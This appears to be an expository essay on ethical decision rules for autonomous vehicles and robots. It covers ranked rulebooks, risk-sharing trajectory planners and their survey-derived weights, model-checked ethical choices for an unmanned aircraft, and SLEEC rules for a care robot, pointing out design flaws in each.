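Under strict priority, the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it, which has awkward results well beyond questions of fault. Suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping and the required gap is one metre. Passing a parked car at 61 centimetres then counts as better than passing at 60, even if the extra centimetre takes the car much further over the lane boundary. Widening the gap beyond a metre brings no further improvement on the clearance rule, but below a metre every extra centimetre takes precedence over lane keeping.

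People don't always judge driving the way a ranked rulebook does. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed experienced drivers pairs of simulated videos and asked which showed more reasonable driving. In one pair, the car came far too close to a vehicle on its right in one video and strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the other. The experts who wrote the study's rulebook had ranked staying on the correct side of the road above keeping clear of other vehicles, but all 14 people who saw the pair preferred the video in which the car strayed.

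Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives an example that shows how far strict priority can go when outcomes are uncertain. A car is driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and is more likely to if the car slows down, because slowing can look like an offer to give way. The car has four options:

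| Trajectory | Chance of a collision | (Speed at impact)² | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | Holds up traffic slightly |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | Holds up traffic, uncomfortable |
| Move over by a metre | 0 | – | Leaves the lane |

Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them. If the car had to reduce every risk as far as it could, it would have to brake hard to a stop whenever it met a group of people on a pavement.

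Wongpiromsarn's answer is to give each rule a threshold and count only the risk above it:

violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, the car carries on. Otherwise it stops, or moves over if the lane-keeping rule allows a deviation of a metre. The choice also depends on how risk is measured. Multiplying the chance of a collision by its severity gives 0.225 for carrying on and 1.75 for slowing gently, so slowing looks worse. Slowing looks better if only the worst possible outcome counts, at 175 against 225 for carrying on. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every choice of measure and threshold. A regulator that set the ranking of the rules but not the measure and thresholds would leave most of the decision to the manufacturer.

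The thresholds need to be set carefully, because a car that accepted a 0.1% chance of hitting someone at every encounter would hit someone about once in every thousand groups it passed. The figures are only an illustration, and a real threshold would have to be far lower.

Thresholds also make the car ignore safety improvements below them, even those that would not compromise any other rule. Developers could fix this by adding a second collision rule, without a threshold, at the bottom of the ranking to break ties. Just above the threshold, the original collision rule again takes strict priority over every rule ranked below it.

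Another option is to merge two rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so that a large loss on one outweighs a small gain on the other. Censi and colleagues tested this on a lane change near a junction, with a parked vehicle in the way. They combined a penalty for changing lanes too late with one for turning sharply, and the car's path depended on the weight they chose. Merging therefore requires someone to decide how much of one violation equals a given amount of the other, which ranking was meant to avoid.

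In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), engineers at TORC Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, sort nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. They enforce this ranking entirely with weights, penalizing violations in each tier far more heavily than those in the tier below. They acknowledge that a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. Because the penalty grows with the square of the violation, very small violations add almost no penalty, and the vehicle ends up just short of full compliance even with the safety rules.

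In return, their planner is fast and keeps a useful record. It makes ten decisions a second, and on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, it took a median of 28 milliseconds per decision and at most 104. At every step it logs how much it relaxed each rule, which would help an engineer or accident investigator. Its average compliance across sixteen safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human drivers'. It did worse than they did on some rules, including speed limits, where its compliance was 2.3 points lower.

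Some departures from strict priority serve only to save computing time. In *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026) allow one route to replace another if its violations are within a set percentage of the other's. This makes the search over a hundred times faster than exact methods. In their small example, the tolerance is 100%, so a route that scores 1.9 on the top rule can replace one that scores 1, even though it is also worse on every other rule. However, a route that does not violate the top rule can be replaced only by another that does not violate it. A company that published its ranking but not its tolerance would give a misleading account of how the car chooses.

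### Do ranked rules match human judgement?

Helou and colleagues' study also measured how often a strict ranking disagrees with people's judgements. They collected 40,560 judgements from 65 people on 1,682 pairs of videos, and compared them with a rulebook of 14 rules that experts had written without seeing the data. The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked, mostly because the car had too little room on the left in one video and on the right in the other. On the rest, the rulebook matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time, only slightly less often than the typical participant, who matched it 84.1% of the time.

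All participants had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. People who mostly walk or cycle might rank the rules differently. The simulations also didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened, which is a serious weakness for judging the highest-ranked rules.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for driving software around a larger rulebook of 19 rules, each written as a formula with a violation measure. The rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so the team sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. On Helou and colleagues' videos, their standard ranking matched the crowd's preference 80.9% of the time. A random forest, a machine-learning model that is much harder to interpret, matched it 82.3% of the time after training on the data.

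Chang and colleagues then let the ranking vary between traffic scenes, but always kept the most critical safety rules at the top. Agreement rose to about 86%. This suggests that people's priorities depend on the situation, though the figure is probably too high, because they chose each ranking to fit the same judgements they scored it against.

In one of these scenes, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The standard ranking favours a sudden manoeuvre, such as a lane change, to give them more room. Most people wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the lack of space. Chang and colleagues infer that responsibility affects how people rank rules, and suggest treating violations the car causes separately from those others cause. This gives some support to nuTonomy's distinction between collisions. But the scene is about keeping a polite distance, and people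 who excuse a car for being too close to a pedestrian may not excuse it for hitting one harder.

The wording of a rule also affected the results. The standard version of "stay on the correct side of the road" applies to the whole car. When Chang and colleagues applied it only to the car's centre point, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 pairs, and agreement with the crowd fell by two percentage points. Measuring the total shortfall in clearance, instead of the shortfall at the worst moment, changed the preference in only six pairs.

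For the benchmark itself, they wrote 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. They tested two simple driving programs in simulation, one that follows a planned path and one trained by trial and error. The table gives the share of runs in which each program broke at least one rule:

| Scenarios | Path follower | Trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Common, without vulnerable road users | 76.6% | 96.9% |
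| Common, with vulnerable road users | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, without vulnerable road users | 99.3% | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% | 92.7% |

These rates are high partly because the test software searches for conditions that make the program fail, and because a minor breach counts as much as a crash. The benchmark's overall score is more informative because it reflects the rules' priority. Each broken rule adds 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, so in a fully ranked list one broken rule always outweighs all the lower ones together. But the score records only whether a rule was broken, not how badly, so a scraped bumper and a high-speed crash into another car add the same amount, although the benchmark's violation measures can distinguish them.

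## A planner that shares risk among road users

A ranked rulebook determines which rule to break when rules conflict, but often every option is lawful and the options differ only in who bears the risk. For example, a self-driving car may be between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the cyclist's risk, while moving left increases the risk to the car's own passengers, because the truck is much heavier than the car. The car has to be somewhere in the lane, so its planner distributes risk between them even if nobody intended it to.

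Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, at the Technical University of Munich, wrote a planner that divides risk among road users by an explicit formula. They described it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) and published the final version under the same title in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2023). They worry that passengers want a car that protects its occupants above all, which gives manufacturers a reason to push risk onto everyone else. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), corrects one of the formulas and adds a survey and further tests.

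The planner repeats four steps, ten times a second:

1. It generates many trajectories for the next two seconds by combining different sideways positions and speeds. For each trajectory, it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected and to the car itself.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four validity levels. From worst to best, these are trajectories that are physically impossible, that lead to a collision, that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and that are valid.
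3. It takes the best level that contains any trajectories and calculates a cost for each of them.
4. The car follows the cheapest trajectory until the next round.

The levels follow strict priority, like ranked rules, while the cost is a weighted sum. For valid trajectories, the sum covers risk, comfort and progress, so a faster trip can outweigh a small increase in risk. If no trajectory is valid, the planner considers only risk, so the car always has a trajectory to follow.

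Two seconds is a short time to look ahead. At 50 km/h the car covers 28 metres in that time. Assuming half a second to react, the car can make an emergency stop within that distance, since braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 19 metres, but braking half as hard takes about 31. Geisslinger found that longer horizons brought no significant improvement in early experiments, but that one second was too short to judge an overtaking manoeuvre.

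### Estimating who would be hurt

A neural network predicts where each road user will go and how uncertain the prediction is. The planner then estimates the probability of a collision by calculating how likely the car is to overlap with them. The estimate leaves out other sources of error, such as pedestrians the sensors miss.

The planner multiplies this probability by the harm, which depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes someone's speed. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, who collide at an angle α, the change for A is

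Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. A second formula turns this into a harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and people outside them. The term c_area reflects which part of a vehicle is hit. In the raw data, crashes on the driver's side looked worse than those on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is always occupied, so they made the two sides equal.

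H is the probability of at least a serious injury on a standard medical scale. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but the formula has to assign each a number, and in effect it treats them alike. A crash that would certainly kill someone and one that would certainly cause a serious but curable injury both score close to 1. The planner also has no information about how many people are in a vehicle. It counts a full bus as one road user, the same as a single cyclist, so minimising the total risk to road users is not the same as minimising the number of people hurt.

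The planner keeps only each road user's highest risk over the two seconds. It considers only collisions that involve the car, so it would ignore a pile-up behind the car even if the car caused it by braking for no reason. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas worried about the same gap in Mobileye's rules.

### Four principles in one formula

Each trajectory now has a list of risks R₁ to Rₙ and a list of harms H₁ to Hₙ. Four principles turn these lists into costs:

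- The Bayes principle asks for the lowest average risk: J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n.
- The equality principle asks for equal risks. J_E is the average difference between two road users' risks, taken over all pairs.
- The maximin principle asks for the mildest worst case, however unlikely: J_M = (largest H)^γ, where the exponent γ is at least 1.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger: J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, where each r is at least 0 and less than 1.

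Why not use just one? Geisslinger answers with three small cases, each with two people and two options. In each case, one principle on its own picks an option that many people would reject:

| Principle used alone | Option it picks | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
| Equality | Both suffer harm 1.0 for certain | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe |
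| Mildest worst case | Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

The second case is absurd and the other two are arguable. The planner therefore adds the principles together with weights w:

J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B/n)·J_R

The 2022 preprint misprints the last term of this formula as w_B·J_B. According to the text, it should use J_R. As printed, the two Bayes terms cancel and average risk drops out. Replacing J_B with J_R does not fully fix the formula, because the preprint also omits the division by n. With three road users, the Bayes term gives each person's risk a weight of one third. If one of them had a responsibility of 0.5, subtracting half of that person's risk would leave a negative weight, and the formula would favor endangering them. The dissertation's version leaves a weight of (1 − r)/n, which is always positive.

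The planner judges responsibility partly by the law. It works out the area that each road user can physically and legally reach, and assigns that road user responsibility for any collision that would happen outside it. It also considers who had room to avoid the crash, so a car that runs into another from behind is responsible. Motor vehicles always carry a small amount of responsibility because their mass makes them dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that assigning responsibility this way will discourage people from stepping in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop.

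They leave the values of r open. They acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for their life, and that the car can't tell them apart. A child running into the road is a more common problem. The model excludes age to avoid discrimination, so a four-year-old would get the same discount as an adult deliberately testing the car's brakes.

### Equal weights are not equal influence

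Giving every principle the same weight isn't neutral, as an invented example with three road users shows. In the example, all the weights are 1, γ is 1 and nobody is responsible for the danger.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.08 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Average difference (J_E) | 0 | 0.02 |
| Worst harm (J_M) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
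| Total cost | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The planner chooses B, even though B's average risk is three times as high as A's, its risks are shared less equally, and every person is in more danger. The worst harm determines the choice because the harm values are much larger than the risk values. If the other two principles have equal weights, the planner chooses A only when the maximin weight is less than a fifth of either one.

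The exponent γ is supposed to correct this. A harm is at most 1, so raising it to a power makes it smaller. Geisslinger describes γ as a discount that brings the average maximin cost into a similar range to the other costs. In the example, it has this effect:

| γ | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 27 | 0.078 | 0.080 |

A moderate exponent widens B's lead because it shrinks 0.6 much faster than 0.9. A wins only when the exponent reaches about 27. Risks on the road are far smaller than in this example. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, the average risk to the car was about 0.00003, and a harm of 0.5 shrinks to that size when γ is 15. At that exponent, a harm of 0.6 counts 15 times as much as a harm of 0.5. γ therefore determines how many slight injuries the planner would accept to avoid one severe injury, so choosing it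 is as much a moral question as choosing the weights.

The preprint and the dissertation define γ but do not give its value. To learn how the tested planner made this trade-off, readers have to check its code, which the team released as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*.

The equality principle gives equal weights another odd effect. Suppose only the safest person's risk rises, by a small amount x. The average risk rises by x/n, but the average difference falls by 2x/n. If w_E is more than half of w_B, the total cost falls, so the planner would choose to put the safest person in more danger even though this helps no one. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The preprint's tests used equal weights, so the formula had this flaw there, though in practice few manoeuvres change only one person's risk.

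### Asking people for the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues want the weights to be set by social consensus and don't recommend any themselves. They accept that countries or even individuals might want different weights. Individual choice seems hard to justify, because the person who sets the weights is in the car and most of the people affected are outside it.

Geisslinger ran an online survey to show how weights could be found, based on John Rawls's idea that people choose fairly when they don't know which position they will occupy. Participants answered nine questions about two unnamed people. In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second unhurt. Option B gives the first a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. The average risk is the same in both options, so the answer shows whether someone cares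 more about equality or about the worst case.

After removing people who clicked through too fast, Geisslinger had 247 participants. Their average weights were 53.5% for lowest average risk, 34.7% for the mildest worst case and 11.7% for equality. For 80.6% of them, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, which would happen only about 7% of the time with random answers. This is decent evidence that the three principles capture how people think about such choices, at least when answering a survey.

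The weights have much weaker support. Most participants were men in their twenties, and most were German. Their opinions varied widely, and Geisslinger concedes that the average is a compromise rather than a consensus.

The survey and the planner also use different scales for harm. The survey questions used harm values directly, while the planner raises them to the power γ. Someone who gave the worst case a weight of 0.35 in the survey was trading a harm of 0.9 against one of 0.6. With γ at 15, those harms become about 0.2 and 0.0005, so using the same weight in the planner changes what people agreed to.

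### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from Europe, the United States and China. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each planner. Taking risk into account reduced it for everyone. The car faced about as much risk with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, but other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less with the ethical planner.

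The simulated accidents gave less clear support. Total harm to others was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

Geisslinger later reran the scenarios with the survey's weights and also tested each principle on its own. Each figure is the sum of the harms from all simulated accidents. The figures for other road users include vulnerable road users.

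| Planner | Car | Other road users | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Mildest worst case | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from them to the car, but the table suggests that more of it shifted to people in other vehicles. Harm to vulnerable road users fell by 1.91, while harm rose by 0.51 for the car and by 1.07 for people in other vehicles. A driver who was hit because the car avoided a cyclist might reasonably question whether anyone had agreed to this shift.

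The combined planner also had little advantage over minimising average risk alone, which caused less harm in total, and less both to the car and to other road users as a whole. The combined planner did better only for vulnerable road users, by 0.08, which could easily be chance. The mildest-worst-case principle, which the survey gave a third of the weight, did almost as badly on its own as ignoring risk.

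The extra principles may still be useful. The planners usually chose trajectories that were hard to tell apart in any one scenario, because a manoeuvre that avoids a crash is good for everyone in it. In a few scenarios, though, the principles led to paths that were more than ten metres apart after two seconds. Geisslinger suggests collecting such cases as test scenarios. That may be the most useful result for a regulator, who could then see how a company's car handles a real conflict between principles without access to its software.

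The other vehicles in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react, so one of them could drive slowly into the back of a stopped car. Because only the self-driving car could act to avoid a collision, the tests had to leave out the responsibility principle, the most contentious of the four. Many scenarios were also designed to be nearly unsolvable, so the accident figures are a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

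The prototype isn't ready for a vehicle either. On one core of a laptop processor, a round with only 25 trajectories takes about 175 milliseconds, but the planner has 100 milliseconds. Geisslinger expects faster code and parallel processing to bring the time down enough. Almost all the extra computation goes into estimating the risks, and the ethical formula accounts for about 0.1% of it.

### How much risk is acceptable?

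The four principles divide risk among people, while the maximum acceptable risk can stop the car from creating that risk at all. Risk below this limit still counts in the cost function, so the planner still gives some weight to reducing it.

Geisslinger gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with trucks coming the other way. Without a risk limit, the car overtakes, and the planner favors overtaking more strongly the further the car's speed falls below its target. With a limit of one in ten million (10⁻⁷), the car stays behind the scooter without needing a specific rule about overtaking scooters.

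Lower limits did not always make the simulated traffic safer. The table gives the average risk in hundred-thousandths, for the standard planner and for the one with the survey's weights, and the total harm for the latter:

| Limit | Average risk, standard | Average risk, survey weights | Total harm, survey weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 3.83 | 15.21 |
| 10⁻³ | 8.29 | 3.38 | 14.13 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.13 | 2.62 | 13.32 |
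| 10⁻⁵ | 7.25 | 2.46 | 12.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8.63 | 2.48 | 12.73 |

Geisslinger attributes the rise at the lowest limits to the other traffic, which doesn't react, so a car that slows down or stops may get hit. The design of the limit probably contributes as well. If no trajectory meets the limit, all of them are allowed again. A planner that otherwise ignores risk then has no constraint on risk at all, which would explain why a strict limit worsens the standard planner's results most.

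A limit on each plan also doesn't cap the risk over a whole journey. An hour contains 1,800 two-second periods, so someone whose risk was 10⁻⁷ in each would suffer a serious injury about once in 5,600 hours. Cars would rarely be at the limit for long, but a public debate about acceptable risk would need the per-plan figure converted to one per hour or per kilometre.

Geisslinger and colleagues point out that society already sets such limits indirectly, for instance when it sets speed limits. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), a follow-up by the Munich team, tries to quantify the risk that people would accept from self-driving cars by comparing them with other kinds of transport. It also takes into account psychological effects on how readily people accept the cars.

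### Are these the philosophers' principles?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) published a critique, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, in the same journal. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarize the objection raised in the debate over the planner, which is that some of its principles have been taken out of context and may directly oppose each other.

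The charge about context is easiest to support for maximin. Geisslinger and colleagues trace it to Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and describe it as giving priority to the worst-off. Rawls was concerned with how well the least advantaged do over their lives under a society's basic institutions. He did not think maximin was a good rule for uncertain choices in general, and one of his conditions for using it was that people had little basis for estimating probabilities, whereas the planner estimates them before it applies the rule. Its "worst-off" person is whoever would be hurt most in a collision, however unlikely. In the three-person example, maximin raised the highest risk that anyone faced from 0.02 to 0.08, which is hard to see as giving priority to the worst-off.

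The conflict between the principles is less of an objection, because the Munich team acknowledges it and uses weights to handle it. But a weighted sum also requires an argument for how much of one principle is worth how much of another, and so far the only argument is a survey whose scale doesn't match the planner's.

In the dissertation, Geisslinger defends the approach as engineering. The planner is a first suggestion meant to improve on what exists, whereas philosophers look for complete and consistent theories. Geisslinger also explains why other principles were left out. Selfishness and altruism both depend on knowing which road user is the car, which Rawls's approach rules out. The planner can't ask for everyone's consent ten times a second. Choosing at random would sometimes mean rejecting the trajectory that looks best, which would be even harder to justify.

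This argument supports building the planner more than it supports calling it fair. The survey weights also bring back a problem that Geisslinger thought the dissertation had solved. The car was never supposed to try to raise a responsible person's risk. The corrected formula guarantees this for the Bayes and responsibility terms together, but not once the equality term is added. With the survey's weights, the cost falls as a truck driver's risk rises if the driver has run a red light, has a responsibility above about 0.55 and is also the safest person in the scene. Few engineers would spot this by looking at the weights, but a theorem prover or a few lines of algebra would reveal it.

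### Risk from the other driver's seat

Tolksdorf and colleagues instead criticise the Munich planner for calculating everyone's risk from the car's own point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes another driver through their blind spot and pulls in ahead. The planner has the car's exact intended path and may rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver has only just seen the car and doesn't know what it will do next.

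Critics say that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt and in how well each can predict the other. They are right about prediction, but the criticism about harm seems mistaken, since the Munich harm model assigns very different harms to the pedestrian and the car in a collision.

Their own planner calculates two risks for each pair of the car and another road user: the car's estimate of its own risk, and the other road user's risk given how uncertain that person is likely to be about the car. An egoistic version minimises the first, an altruistic version the second, and a collective version the average of the two. Each version is also designed to make good progress. They ran 683 scenarios, most of them at T-junctions, with low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car.

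Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic version had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car. A planner that minimises the collective cost should score well on that measure, so the sizes of these changes are more informative than the collective version's win. The figures are costs calculated by the planner, not injuries, and as in Munich, the other traffic did not react to the car.

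The collective version doesn't always drive more timidly. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its behavior well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they were less able to predict it.

The car can't see what other people expect of it. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty levels by hand, and note that models for estimating them are at an early stage. Someone would also have to decide how to treat drivers who are uncertain because they are looking at their phones. The collective planner would give them more room, but under the Munich responsibility principle, their risk would count for less if the distraction made them stray out of their lane.

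## Robots and aircraft whose ethical rules are checked by machine

The Munich team ran its planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, but those tests cannot show what it would do in other scenarios. If a decision is simple enough, a model checker can check every case. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) does this for an unmanned aircraft that has to choose an emergency plan when every plan may break some ethical principle. Other researchers have since brought ethicists, lawyers and engineers together to write rules for care robots, and have built tools that search the rules for faults. Both groups want ethical rules to be checked like any other software requirement.

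### The least bad emergency plan

An agent makes the aircraft's high-level decisions. This agent is a program that stores the information it treats as true as "beliefs" and picks plans to reach its goals. Programmers write its normal plans in advance, and these plans follow the Rules of the Air, the traffic code for pilots. The agent uses ethical ranking only when no stored plan applies or every applicable one has failed. It then requests new plans from a route planner, which labels each one with the principles it risks breaking.

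Each principle has a numerical rank, with higher numbers for worse violations. The ranks have strict priority, as in a rulebook, so the agent compares two plans at the highest rank where they differ and prefers the one that breaks fewer principles at that rank. The agent records only whether a plan breaks a principle, not how severe or probable the violation is.

An earlier version of the work, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues' *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, follows the aircraft through a meeting with an erratic pilot:

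1. An unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the other aircraft stays on a collision course.
2. The agent's only stored plan is to turn right again, so it asks for new plans and gets the three in the table.
3. It turns left, because the worst principle that this plan breaks has rank 2, against rank 4 for the others.
4. The intruder matches the turn. The two remaining plans both risk hitting an aircraft, but an emergency landing also risks hitting something on the ground. The agent returns to base.

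| Plan | Principles it risks breaking (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn right to avoid a collision (2) |
| Return to base | Do not hit other aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | Do not hit other aircraft (4), do not hit objects on the ground (3), stay above 500 feet (2) |

For this scenario, Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each principle φ. In words, each has roughly this form:

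□(the chosen plan breaks φ → every untried plan breaks φ or something at least as serious)

The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so that the plans could succeed or fail in every possible order. It explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each property.

The four properties would not catch every mistake. If a bug made the agent pick the worse plan, attempting the emergency landing before returning to base, all four would still hold because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues note that checking further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the best option.

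### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers the agent's choice, given its beliefs and its ranking, so the 2016 paper states that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

Those beliefs may be false. The labels come from the route planner, and in the early tests the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each emergency. If a real planner failed to detect the people in a field and labelled it empty, the agent would land there and the theorem would still hold.

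The ranking may be wrong too, as an example in the earlier paper accidentally shows. In another of its emergencies, the unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. The text gives hitting the manned aircraft the worst rank, 4, and damage to the unmanned one the mildest, 1, so the agent swerves left into the runway lights. The printed code reverses these numbers, probably by mistake. An agent that used the code's numbers and treated 4 as the worst rank would continue straight into the manned aircraft, and a proof that it obeyed its ranking would still succeed.

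In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) look back on this work and distinguish two kinds of check. The first is whether the program follows its ethical theory. In their example, a robot uses Isaac Asimov's laws to decide how to intercept a person walking towards danger. The model checker confirmed that the robot chose a task that broke the third law, which protects the robot itself, only when every other task broke the first or second. This shows that the program applies the laws correctly, though Dennis and Fisher chose them only for testing and think they have obvious shortcomings.

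The researchers validate the rules on scenarios for which they have already identified the right answer. The 2016 aircraft had to make an emergency landing, and its possible sites were an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The model checker checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft used the road only when no empty field was available.

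But the road and the power lines tied in the ranking, since both carried only the label for damage to property. The earlier paper used more detailed labels, and the road ranked higher there because landing near the power lines also put objects on the ground and the aircraft itself at risk. Drechsler and Plump have written a small program that ranks actions in a similar way and reports such ties, so that a person can decide or add the missing principle.

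### A house that would not evacuate

Some researchers argue that ethical software needs no further check once the people affected have reviewed and approved its values. Dennis and Fisher respond with a mistake they made when they programmed a smart home to follow the doctrine of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology that allows a bad side effect but not a bad means to a good end. Lighting the house had a value of −1 because it uses electricity, and getting people to safety had a value of 10.

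In the model, the house catches fire one night, and people can leave only if the lights are on so that they can see. The lights are therefore a means to the evacuation. Because they have a negative value, the doctrine forbids the plan, and the house does not evacuate anyone.

Each value and causal link looks sensible, and most people would probably have approved them. The fault appears only when someone follows the whole chain, or uses a model checker to test whether the house always evacuates in a fire, by day and by night. Dennis and Fisher could not at first agree on a repair. They now lean towards treating the electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. Attaching the −1 there removes the objection and changes the moral verdict, because the electricity still counts as a harm but no longer helps anyone escape.

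### How ethicists, lawyers and engineers write a rule

A method for writing such rules with people from several professions uses the acronym SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, explain it with a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help in an emergency. The rule writers go from a broad principle to a rule in four steps:

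1. They list what the robot can perceive and do. It has a camera, for example, which lets it notice a fall but also raises questions of privacy.
2. They pick the principles that matter for these abilities, such as respect for the user's autonomy.
3. They replace each principle with something the robot can detect or do. For autonomy, this could be asking whether the user assents, which the robot can do with speech recognition.
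4. They write a rule in a small formal language that stays close to English.

A rule has the form "when this happens, then do that within a time limit, unless". A condition after "unless" can cancel the duty or replace it with another, which makes the rule defeasible. If the robot lacks an ability that the team needs, the team goes back to the first step. If the team cannot settle on a stable set of rules and abilities, the project stops, which Calinescu and colleagues regard as a good outcome.

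Much of the moral decision happens in the third step. A person's autonomy involves more than saying yes or no to a robot, but the formal rule includes only the person's assent. Someone with dementia, for example, may refuse help that they would normally want.

### One rule, two exceptions and a fire

The robot's rule for falls starts simply:

when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

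Some people who fall are unhurt and don't want an ambulance, so the team adds an exception:

unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

An unconscious person cannot assent. With this exception, the robot could therefore never call for help in time for someone who had passed out, which is the case where help matters most. A tool called LEGOS-SLEEC can find this fault by searching for a behaviour that obeys every rule and still achieves something the robot is meant to do. If there is none, the rules are too restrictive. A second exception repairs the rule:

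unless (not userResponsive) then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

Calinescu and colleagues write this repair as an extra condition inside the first exception, which has the same effect. The robot must now be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether it gets a response.

The robot also has a rule about fire:

when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes

Suppose the user falls, answers the robot and refuses help. The robot must not call anyone for the next four minutes. A minute later the smoke alarm goes off, and the robot must call within two minutes, so it cannot obey both rules. "Respect a refusal" and "report a fire" don't seem to conflict in English, because people understand that the refusal was about the fall, but the formal rule bans all calls, whatever the reason.

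Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, so that the robot always has time to call if the alarm sounds after the fall. But this shortens the protection for every user who refuses help, including the great majority who have no kitchen fire. An exception for smoke would have kept the four minutes of protection.

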